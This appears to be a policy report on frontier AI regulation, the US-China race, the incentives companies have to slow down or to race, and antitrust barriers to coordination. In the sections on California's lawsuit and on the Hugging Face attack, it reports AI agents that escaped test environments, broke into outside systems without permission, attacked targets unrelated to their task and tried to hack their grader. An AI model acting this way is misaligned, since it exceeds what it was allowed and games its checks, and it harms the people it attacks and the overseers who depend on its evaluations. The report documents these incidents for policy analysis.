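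| **Largest fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Status in December 2026** | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties began in August 2025, and fines became possible in August 2026 |

None of these rules limits how fast a company can make its models more capable. Gan's model suggests that companies under such rules would still have most of their reasons to hurry.

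### Making companies keep their own promises

In 2024 California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as a narrower, "light-touch" law that relies on transparency to keep people safe. The law requires covered companies to explain how they will prevent disasters that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, and to report serious incidents to the state.

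Legislators weakened SB 53 before passing it. According to a later analysis by the California State Assembly, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and stopped counting some kinds of incident unless somebody was harmed. They also changed the bill so that the public cannot see companies' risk assessments of models used only internally, and only the state gets a confidential summary. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that the changes followed lobbying by the technology industry.

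A $1 million fine is about eight minutes of sales at the annual revenue rate of $65 billion that Anthropic passed in August. Suppose a company with that revenue could gain $100 million by releasing a model before finishing the tests in its safety plan. Even if California were certain to find out, a single fine would take back only 1 per cent of the gain. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $1.95 billion, which would deter it if the chance of paying the full fine were above about 5 per cent. The gap between the two penalties is very large, even though a state could count many violations in one release and bad publicity would add to the deterrent under either law.

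SB 53 still gives companies' promises some legal force. But its penalty is far lighter than those that can end a race in Choi and colleagues' model, and companies can rewrite their promises. Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause less than two months after the law took effect. SB 53 only requires a company that makes such a change to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

An early dispute showed that compliance can depend on how a company words its plan. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February. OpenAI had rated the model as a high risk for hacking. The watchdog said OpenAI's plan required extra safeguards for a model with this rating, to prevent it from deceiving people or sabotaging research.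 OpenAI replied that the plan required those safeguards only if the model could also work alone for long periods, and it believed the model couldn't. It conceded that the plan's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for that ability.

The head of the Midas Project called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because of "how low the floor SB 53 sets". A company that makes weak or vague promises is less likely to break the law than one that makes demanding, precise ones. This gives every company a reason to promise less, though publishing the plans may counteract it if customers, employees or journalists compare them and embarrass the company with the weakest.

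### California sues OpenAI

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), he called the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and said it was one of 80 known incidents. No court has yet tested these allegations.

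The claims summarized in *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026) are that OpenAI tested powerful models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. They rest on California's general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Under SB 53, the state would have to argue that OpenAI broke its own plan, failed to report something or made a false statement. The older laws may therefore come closer to setting a minimum level of care, although companies can't know what that minimum is until a court decides.

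Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and hand over any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He is also asking for $2,500 per violation. Taking back profits alone does not deter a company unless detection is certain. In the example with a gain of 10 and a 40 per cent chance of detection, a company that only has to return its gain if caught still keeps 6 on average. An order to change its practices could matter more, because it could force OpenAI to slow down or take precautions.

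OpenAI told reporters that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. That would not excuse inadequate safeguards, but it points to a weakness of suing one company at a time. An order that binds only OpenAI could put it at a disadvantage against equally careless rivals. A ruling that made other developers expect the same treatment would work more like a common rule, but developers may have released several new generations of models by the time appeals are over.

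### The European minimum

The EU AI Act goes further than either state law because it requires companies to reduce serious risks, regardless of what they have promised. The Act presumes that this duty applies to any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Developers of covered models must also test them, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand changes or order a company to withdraw a model from the European market.

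A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how companies can meet these duties. Under its safety and security chapter, a company defines in advance what level of risk it would accept, has outside experts evaluate its models in most cases, and goes ahead only if the risk is acceptable. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

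Companies still choose the threshold for acceptable risk, so two of them could comply while taking quite different amounts of care. Unlike California, the Commission can challenge a threshold for being too low. The effect depends on whether it does so, and it has been able to impose fines only since August.

### When standards fall and when they spread

Governments compete for companies, jobs and tax revenue, so their rules can become part of the race. Two patterns are familiar from other industries.

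In the first pattern, business moves to the place with the laxest rules. Shipowners can register a vessel in Panama or Liberia while running it from Greece, which for decades helped them avoid stricter safety and labour laws. A country that tightened its rules mostly lost ships. In response, European countries began jointly inspecting ships that entered their ports in 1982, wherever the ships were registered. Owners could not avoid these inspections without giving up the business they did in those ports.

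In the second pattern, a strict standard spreads from a large market. California set tough limits on car exhaust, and manufacturers complied because the state had so many buyers. Other American states later adopted the same limits. The political scientist David Vogel named this the California effect. The legal scholar Anu Bradford described a similar Brussels effect, in which companies follow EU rules worldwide because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two.

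Which pattern AI follows depends partly on whether a law applies where a company works or where it sells. New York's law and the EU's both cover developers based elsewhere, so a company that wanted customers there couldn't avoid them by moving its head office. Safety testing for one market also easily benefits others, because a company that has tested a model and fixed its faults for Europe has little reason to release the unfixed version elsewhere.

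Companies can more easily limit where they sell a model. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the EU, saying that European regulation was unpredictable. A rule that applies when a company offers a model to the public may also come too late for dangers that arise earlier, as when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during testing. A developer could train and test a model in a country with no such law, use it internally, and never offer it for sale anywhere.

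A standard is already spreading among American states. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states. New York rewrote its RAISE Act to match SB 53. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also lists an Illinois bill, SB 315, among the transparency laws that Anthropic helped pass.

In New York, however, the spread lowered the standard. The final version of the bill dropped the legislature's original ban on releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also reduced the penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later ones from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes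 Governor Kathy Hochul's objection that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Vagueness is a reasonable objection, but it doesn't explain the smaller fines.

New York kept some requirements of its own. It created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That office could raise the standard without a new vote in the legislature.

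### Washington against the states

Republicans in Congress have tried several times to stop states from regulating AI, which is known as pre-emption. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Supporters tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general opposed putting the ban in the annual defence bill (California Attorney General's Office, 2025, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*), and Congress left it out.

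President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order can lead to lawsuits and put pressure on states, but it can't cancel their laws. Hochul still signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

More recent proposals would replace the state laws with federal duties. In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House published a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws on the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little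 about the dangers of advanced AI.

In September, Senate negotiators went further with a draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). It too would override state laws. Congress had enacted neither proposal by the start of December 2026, so the state laws remained in force.

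Pre-emption could make companies more or less careful, depending on what replaces the state laws. A single national rule would do more than fifty different ones to keep companies from competing by cutting safety, since no state could attract them by asking less of them. The Senate draft would probably set a higher standard than SB 53. A ban on state laws with no federal duties would leave companies bound only by the general laws that Bonta is using, and perhaps by even less.

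Some of the companies want stricter rules too. Amodei argues that transparency laws were the right start but are no longer enough, and compares AI to aircraft, which have to pass safety tests before they fly. He wants independent testers to check powerful models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. The government could then block a model that failed. He outlined such a law again in November 2026, when he also argued for slowing down. A company that asks for such a law might also hope for rules that suit its own methods, which is a reason to check the details but not to dismiss the request.

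### Delays in Brussels

The EU has also weakened its plans for fear of falling behind. In February 2025 the European Commission said it would withdraw a proposed law that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. That July, dozens of European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in parts of the AI Act so that Europe could compete. The Commission refused, but four months later it proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to the later dates in May 2026.

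The Commission said the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply weren't ready, which was true. But it presented the delay as part of a wider programme to make Europe more competitive, so it is hard to argue that competition played no part.

The postponement did not cover the duties for the most powerful general-purpose models. Those duties may have been easier for European politicians to keep because they fall on a few companies, most of them American. They apply only to companies that want to offer their models in Europe. A Chinese developer that stays out of the European and American markets has no reason to obey any of these laws.

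## Whether an American lead over China buys time for safety

Opponents of strict safety laws argue that the United States would lose its lead in AI to China by being careful. Some people who want to slow down think American companies are far enough ahead to do months of extra safety work and stay ahead. A separate argument is that an American attempt to win decisively would make China race harder or even attack. The last two arguments could both be right, because a government can use the lead it has without trying to make it decisive.

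### What nine months buys

Suppose American companies are nine months ahead, meaning Chinese companies need nine months to reach today's American level. If the American companies slow to half speed and the Chinese companies keep their pace, the gap shrinks by half a month every month, and the Chinese companies catch up after 18 months. In that time, the American companies make the progress that would normally take nine months, which gives them nine extra months for safety work.

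| American speed | Chinese draw level after | American progress by then | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stopped** | 9 months | None | 9 months |
| **One-quarter** | 12 months | 3 months' worth | 9 months |
| **Half** | 18 months | 9 months' worth | 9 months |
| **Three-quarters** | 36 months | 27 months' worth | 9 months |

However much the Americans slow down, the total time they gain before China catches up equals their lead. If they go at a fraction *s* of full speed, the gap closes by 1 − *s* months per month, so a lead of *L* months lasts *L*/(1 − *s*) months. In each of those months they gain 1 − *s* months compared with going at full speed, for a total of *L*. Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead follows the same reasoning. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) examines that view critically.

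AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* favours slowing down most when AI is already doing much of the research, because the danger is greater then and the models are more useful for safety work. A company that stops today uses up its lead studying weaker models. Whenever a company uses up its whole lead, it ends up level with its rival, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, two evenly matched teams take no precautions. A leader that wants to stay careful therefore has to keep part of its lead.

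The time gained also depends on how fast the Chinese companies move. If they respond to the slowdown by going a quarter faster, they catch up after 12 months instead of 18, and slowing to half speed gains the Americans only six months.

Copying has the opposite effect, because a rival that depends on the leader's work slows down when the leader does. The AI Futures Project puts the current lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the Americans stopped. If the lead is six months, Chinese companies with nothing new to copy would go at half their present speed. Suppose the other half of their speed is proportional to American speed. If the Americans then slow to half speed, the Chinese slow to three-quarters, so the lead shrinks by a quarter of a month each month and lasts 24 months. The Americans would have made the same progress in 12 months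 at their present speed, so slowing down gives them 12 extra months.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, make the same distinction. They separate what Chinese companies achieve with their own chips, staff and data from what they get through smuggled chips, spying and distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. They think distillation deserves the most attention because it may contribute a lot and is relatively easy to stop. In the example above, if the Americans could stop all copying, Chinese companies would go at half speed. American companies could then go at half speed too without losing any of their lead.

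Theft could also erase a lead. American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined government, so China might steal a very capable model soon after its developer finished it. The AI Futures Project suggests that slowing down while improving security could leave the United States further ahead when it matters most.

How much a year would help is very uncertain. Gan took the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. In that example, careful regulation could keep the United States ahead of China while cutting the chance of catastrophe to about 40 per cent, which is still very high.

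### How far ahead American companies are

Many estimates put the American lead at seven or eight months. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, though the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months, citing American limits on chip sales and a crackdown on distillation.

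Other comparisons make the gap look smaller. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reported that the best American and Chinese models were only 2.7 per cent apart. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched one American model within 93 days, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). In October, Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026) reported that the model had passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index. By December, it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on that index, according to EconoTimes.

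A small difference in test scores can reflect many months of work, and a model can do well on general tests while lagging in a dangerous skill. CAISI and its British counterpart found in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that Moonshot's previous model was much worse at hacking than the newest leading models. These comparisons also mostly cover released models, so they miss any lead an American company has while it withholds its best model, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

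The American lead in computing power is larger. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American share of computing capacity at 77 per cent and the Chinese share at 12 per cent, a ratio of more than six to one. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that the Americans would have 14.3 million AI chips by the end of 2025 and the Chinese 4.6 million. That is about three to one by count, but American chips are more powerful. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put the ratio of total computing power at ten to one and rising. American companies also plan to spend more. Brookings notes that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

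This lead depends partly on export controls. Since 2022 the US government has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, but the Trump administration has allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* puts that chip about 32 per cent ahead of China's best, the Huawei 910C, in processing power and 50 per cent ahead in memory bandwidth. The article warns that the current controls don't protect the American lead in relative terms.

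### Slowing down with nine times the computing power

Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an essay published by the research group Forethought, that the main American advantage is computing power rather than a few months' lead in research. Parrack estimates that the US has nine times as much computing power as China, and that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. The company can't turn all of that into faster research, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack guesses that it could do research about 1.9 times as fast as its counterpart if both had equally capable models.

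An American company that had used up its lead could therefore keep pace with its Chinese counterpart using about 29 per cent of its own computing power, and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers. If it devoted twice as much computing power to research as its rival did, it would go about 1.4 times as fast by the same square-root rule and still have over 40 per cent left. On this view, American companies could keep making time for safety work after their lead was gone, because they could slow to China's speed and stay there.

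If American companies already did research nearly twice as fast as Chinese ones, though, their lead should have grown steadily, and Epoch AI's average of seven months suggests that it has stayed fairly small. Chinese companies could have kept up by copying American work. If so, a speed advantage of 1.9 implies that they would go at about half their present speed without it, and the AI Futures Project's figures imply between a third and two-thirds. But these are two rough guesses that happen to agree. Parrack also expects computing power to matter more as AI takes over more of the research, so past progress may understate its effect.

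Parrack adds that slowing down may delay progress less than it seems to. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had delayed OpenAI by weeks to months by October, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of those setbacks.

Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run far more copies of them in its businesses and armed forces. Parrack calculates that if China put half its computing power into research and one American company matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much computing power left for other uses as China. If four American companies each matched it separately, the ratio would still be 14 to one.

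One of three objections Parrack considers is that China could pool its companies' chips while American companies remained separate. The Americans would probably still be ahead, but by less. If the largest American company had a fifth of the country's computing power (an invented share), it would have 1.8 times as much as all of China. By the square-root rule, it could do research about 1.3 times as fast as a single Chinese project using all of China's computing power.

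A more serious objection is that export controls might fail during the slowdown. If the ratio of American to Chinese computing power fell from 9:1 to 3:1, and the ratio between the leading companies shrank in proportion, the American company would have only about 1.2 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, and its speed advantage would almost disappear. Parrack's case for slowing down therefore depends on the American government restricting chip sales, but it has recently been loosening those restrictions.

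The last objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. The AI Futures Project replies that American companies could speed up again if China were about to become dominant. But officials would have to notice this in time, which the US government failed to do with the first Soviet atomic bomb.

### A lead that rivals won't accept

The American lead Parrack discusses gives Americans a margin of safety, but a rival may see it as preparation for domination. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival become strong enough to dominate everyone else. The great power might start with spying and covert interference with training. If that failed, it could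 attack the power supply or cooling of the rival's data centres, and eventually bomb the centres themselves.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a standoff in which each government refrains from seeking dominance because it expects the others to sabotage the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If they are right, a decisive lead is dangerous to pursue, but a lead of a few months that threatens nobody may be safe to keep and use.

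This kind of deterrence would be less reliable than nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a government considering sabotage would have to judge from intelligence reports how close a secret project was to success. Such estimates can be wrong, as when Washington overestimated the German bomb project and underestimated the Soviet one. Sabotage might only delay a project that had copies of its model in several places, and it could start a war. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became lasting.

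In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman use this danger to argue against racing at all. The usual reason to race is that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. If that is true, they argue, the trailing country has a strong reason to attack before it loses. Both countries also have a reason to skimp on safety, which makes them more likely to lose control of the technology. And whoever controls the winning system could use its power against democracy at home. If superintelligence wouldn't bring such an advantage, there is much less reason to race for it.

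Katzke and Futerman conclude that the contest is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. They make a strong case that two countries do better by holding back together than by racing. They don't settle what one country should do if it is sure the other will race, since by holding back it would still face the danger from the other's system and would lose its own chance of winning.

### Racing at an expected loss

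David Tan's December 2025 model, presented in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), assumes that the first country to deploy AGI gains almost everything and the second almost nothing, while a catastrophe would ruin both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that success is worth 100 to the winner, a catastrophe is worth −500 to each country, and the chance of a catastrophe is 40 per cent whoever deploys first.

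The country that goes first can expect 60 from winning minus 200 from the risk of catastrophe, or −140. The second can expect −200. Each country therefore prefers to go first, although both would get 0 if neither deployed. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the expected payoffs would fall to −1,940 for the first country and −2,000 for the second. Going first would still be better by 60, because a country faces the same expected loss from catastrophe whether it goes first or second.

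Tan calls the conditions in which countries deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe enlarges this region because it makes more deployments an expected loss without giving any country a reason to wait. Tan therefore expects that even a serious accident, if short of a global disaster, would not stop the race.

The result holds only if the rival will go ahead regardless. Tan contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which two players decide beforehand whether to race. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the expected harm from unsafe AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

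Tan's argument also assumes that hurrying leaves the danger unchanged. If going first meant cutting corners and raised the chance of catastrophe from 40 to 50 per cent, the first country in the example could expect −200, the same as if it let the other win. If the catastrophe were any worse, letting the other win would be better. A government that thinks its own haste adds to the danger therefore has a reason to slow down that Tan's cancellation leaves out.

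Tan proposes making developers liable for the damage they cause, or having the winner share the prize. A large enough liability or share would eliminate the suicide region. Both are much harder to arrange between governments than between companies, because no court can make a great power pay, and a country with overwhelming military power could refuse to share. Tan also thinks inspections would slow the race during development but leave a dangerous period at the end, when either side might stop complying and try to finish first.

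### Whether there is a race to win

Tan's conclusion would be much weaker if coming second weren't so bad. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that coming second isn't so bad, because AI has no finish line. They argue that a military lead would be temporary unless the leader used it to conquer or permanently disable its rival. If American officials mean that by winning, they think Americans should debate the goal openly. In business, customers can switch easily between models, so being first may not bring lasting dominance.

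They also argue that a leader's discoveries help its rivals. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek published a comparable model four months later. Anthropic says DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax distilled its models through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) cites a White House memo that accused Chinese organizations of "industrial-scale" theft of AI.

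The steady gap that Epoch AI measured fits this account. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some leads have lasted for decades because they depend on factories and practical know-how that are hard to copy, as with stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. That exception is important here because the American lead in computing power depends on these chip-printing machines.

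Recursive self-improvement is the most serious challenge to Arbel and Tokson's view. If AI that does AI research greatly speeds up progress, a country that gets there a few months early could be far ahead in capability by the time its rival does. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to limit the effect, and they think competitors would catch up once their own systems began improving themselves. Nobody knows yet whether they are right, and a government could reasonably worry because the lead would be so valuable if they are wrong.

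Even if the prize is small, two countries can end up racing because they believe they are in a race. Arbel and Tokson point out that each country's spending looks threatening to the other, which creates a security dilemma. The Trump administration titled its AI Action Plan "Winning the Race" and used the race to argue for fewer rules. Hegseth said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". These officials have treated the lead as something to extend, so there is little sign that a longer one would make them more careful.

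Chinese aims are less clear. DeepSeek and Alibaba also talk about building AGI, but Brookings says China's overall approach differs from America's. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses on spreading AI through industry, science and public services, and sets a target of over 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027.

This is modest evidence that China isn't racing for superintelligence. Companies that are short of chips have reason to focus on cheap, useful products even if they would rather build something else, and they might change course if they had more chips. A government can also leave a secret programme out of its published plans, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. But the evidence is strong enough that Tan's assumption that a rival will go ahead regardless is a poor starting point for policy.

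### What Trump and Xi agreed

Before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, urged the two governments to discuss the risk of losing control of AI and ways to slow its development. It didn't expect a treaty, but it thought recent incidents with rogue AI had created an opportunity for such talks.

The leaders agreed to communicate more about AI, but not to slow its development. Both governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), announced a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due no later than November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither statement on AI limited what either country could build. The leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US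 agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

The two sides didn't even fully agree on what to call the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had accepted Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement still called it AI. According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity, while Xi said it must develop under human control.

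The incident channel could still be useful. If a runaway AI system attacked Chinese computers, American officials could explain this to China before it mistook the incident for an attack by the US government. That would make the standoff Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe less likely to turn into a war by mistake. But a government can report accidents promptly without slowing its AI development.

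About a week after the summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). He instead announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six large American technology companies.

People who want a deal disagree about whether a bigger American lead would help. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese companies, argues that tighter chip controls would make successful safety talks with China more likely. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks China will never accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and wants the United States to threaten to restrict trade to obtain a mutual agreement. The two positions conflict only if the United States insists on keeping its whole lead instead of bargaining with it.

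## The pledges to slow down in autumn 2026

While the American and Chinese governments agreed only to talk, the heads of rival American companies began saying they wanted to slow down. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slower pace across the industry on 12 September 2026, and Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis agreed with him the same day. By early December, Anthropic had postponed a training run and OpenAI had proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, but both companies had also kept releasing stronger models.

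### The attack on Hugging Face

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, cites an investigation by the evaluator METR and describes the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective". Without being told to, they attacked targets unrelated to their task. Some sacrificed themselves so the group would succeed. They also tried to hack the grader that evaluated their performance.

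The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group with the same faults might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Other companies had similar, milder accidents. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, mentions a testing incident at Meta and four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other people's systems without permission. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, pressure from rivals could explain why the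 executives didn't listen, but so could overconfidence.

### Amodei's plan

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. One was the attack, which he said every frontier company should treat as if it had happened to them. The other was recursive self-improvement. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and that this progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI.

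He called for pacing, which means building AI slowly enough for safety work to keep up, without halting training or technical progress. In the first step of his plan, outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with roughly the access of an employee, much as government supervisors already work among the staff of some banks. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did.

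Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because companies would have had nothing useful to do with the time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people much, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if companies spent it on alignment.

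This view is convenient for someone whose company spent those three years catching up with OpenAI, but it matches the AI Futures Project's advice to save most of a slowdown for when AI is doing much of the research.

The agreement of Musk, Altman and Hassabis proves little by itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, even a company that plans to cut corners would like everyone else to slow down. In the stag hunt, the same agreement can be sincere and useful, because it may give each company enough trust in the others to slow down too. The companies' later actions are better evidence of which game they were playing.

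### The White House accord

Trump met the companies' leaders at the White House on 29 September. PBS News' *Trump announces accord signed by top AI companies to 'self-police' development* (2026) notes that many of them had called for a slowdown, but the accord they signed doesn't limit how fast any of them can develop AI.

The American Presidency Project, an archive of presidential documents, lists the text as "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The signers were Trump, Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI.

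Each company promises four "layers of controls and audits", which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes in detail. The right-hand column lists some decisions the accord leaves to the company.

| Layer | What the company promises | What it still decides |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal controls** | To monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including the risks of hacking and of biological and chemical weapons, and to keep them from breaking into other systems | How much risk is too much |
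| **Internal checks** | To have a team make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | How much power the team has |
| **Outside audit** | To have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work as intended | Which auditor to hire, and what it may see |
| **Board oversight** | To have an independent committee of directors receive the reports and make sure that someone fixes any problems | Whether to stop a dangerous project |

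The accord sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. The outside auditor checks whether a company's controls work as intended, so a company could pass even if its controls were weak by design. Board oversight may not restrain Meta much, because Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors. Gan expects the accord to leave the race largely unchanged, since audits don't limit speed.

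The commitments could still help with the least careful companies. A signer that has never let an outsider examine its controls now has to find an auditor or break a public promise. Breaking it could carry some legal risk, since states can sue companies that mislead the public, as California is doing with OpenAI. The signers also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and they acknowledged that turning the commitments into law might eventually make sense.

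Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. The same day, OpenAI launched products that let AI act more independently, including a new personal assistant.

### What antitrust law forbids

The second step in Amodei's plan is an agreement among companies, and he writes that some useful forms of it are "legally challenging" and will need government support. The main difficulty is the Sherman Act of 1890, an American antitrust law that forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed to postpone their next models by six months, customers would have to wait for better products, much as drivers would pay more if oil companies agreed to pump less. Courts usually condemn agreements to limit output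 without asking whether the companies meant well. Customers can sue for three times their losses, and executives can go to prison for up to ten years.

Safety is a weak defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Court answered that a defendant can't justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful, and that such arguments belong in Congress. AI companies that agreed to slow down would have to make almost the same argument.

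*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may also deter companies from milder cooperation, such as testing models together, sharing information and pooling resources, even when this would clearly be beneficial. In June 2026, after Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated and verified pause, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent one.

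This is a particular problem in a stag hunt, because each company needs assurance that its rivals will hold back, and a court could treat that assurance as evidence of a conspiracy.

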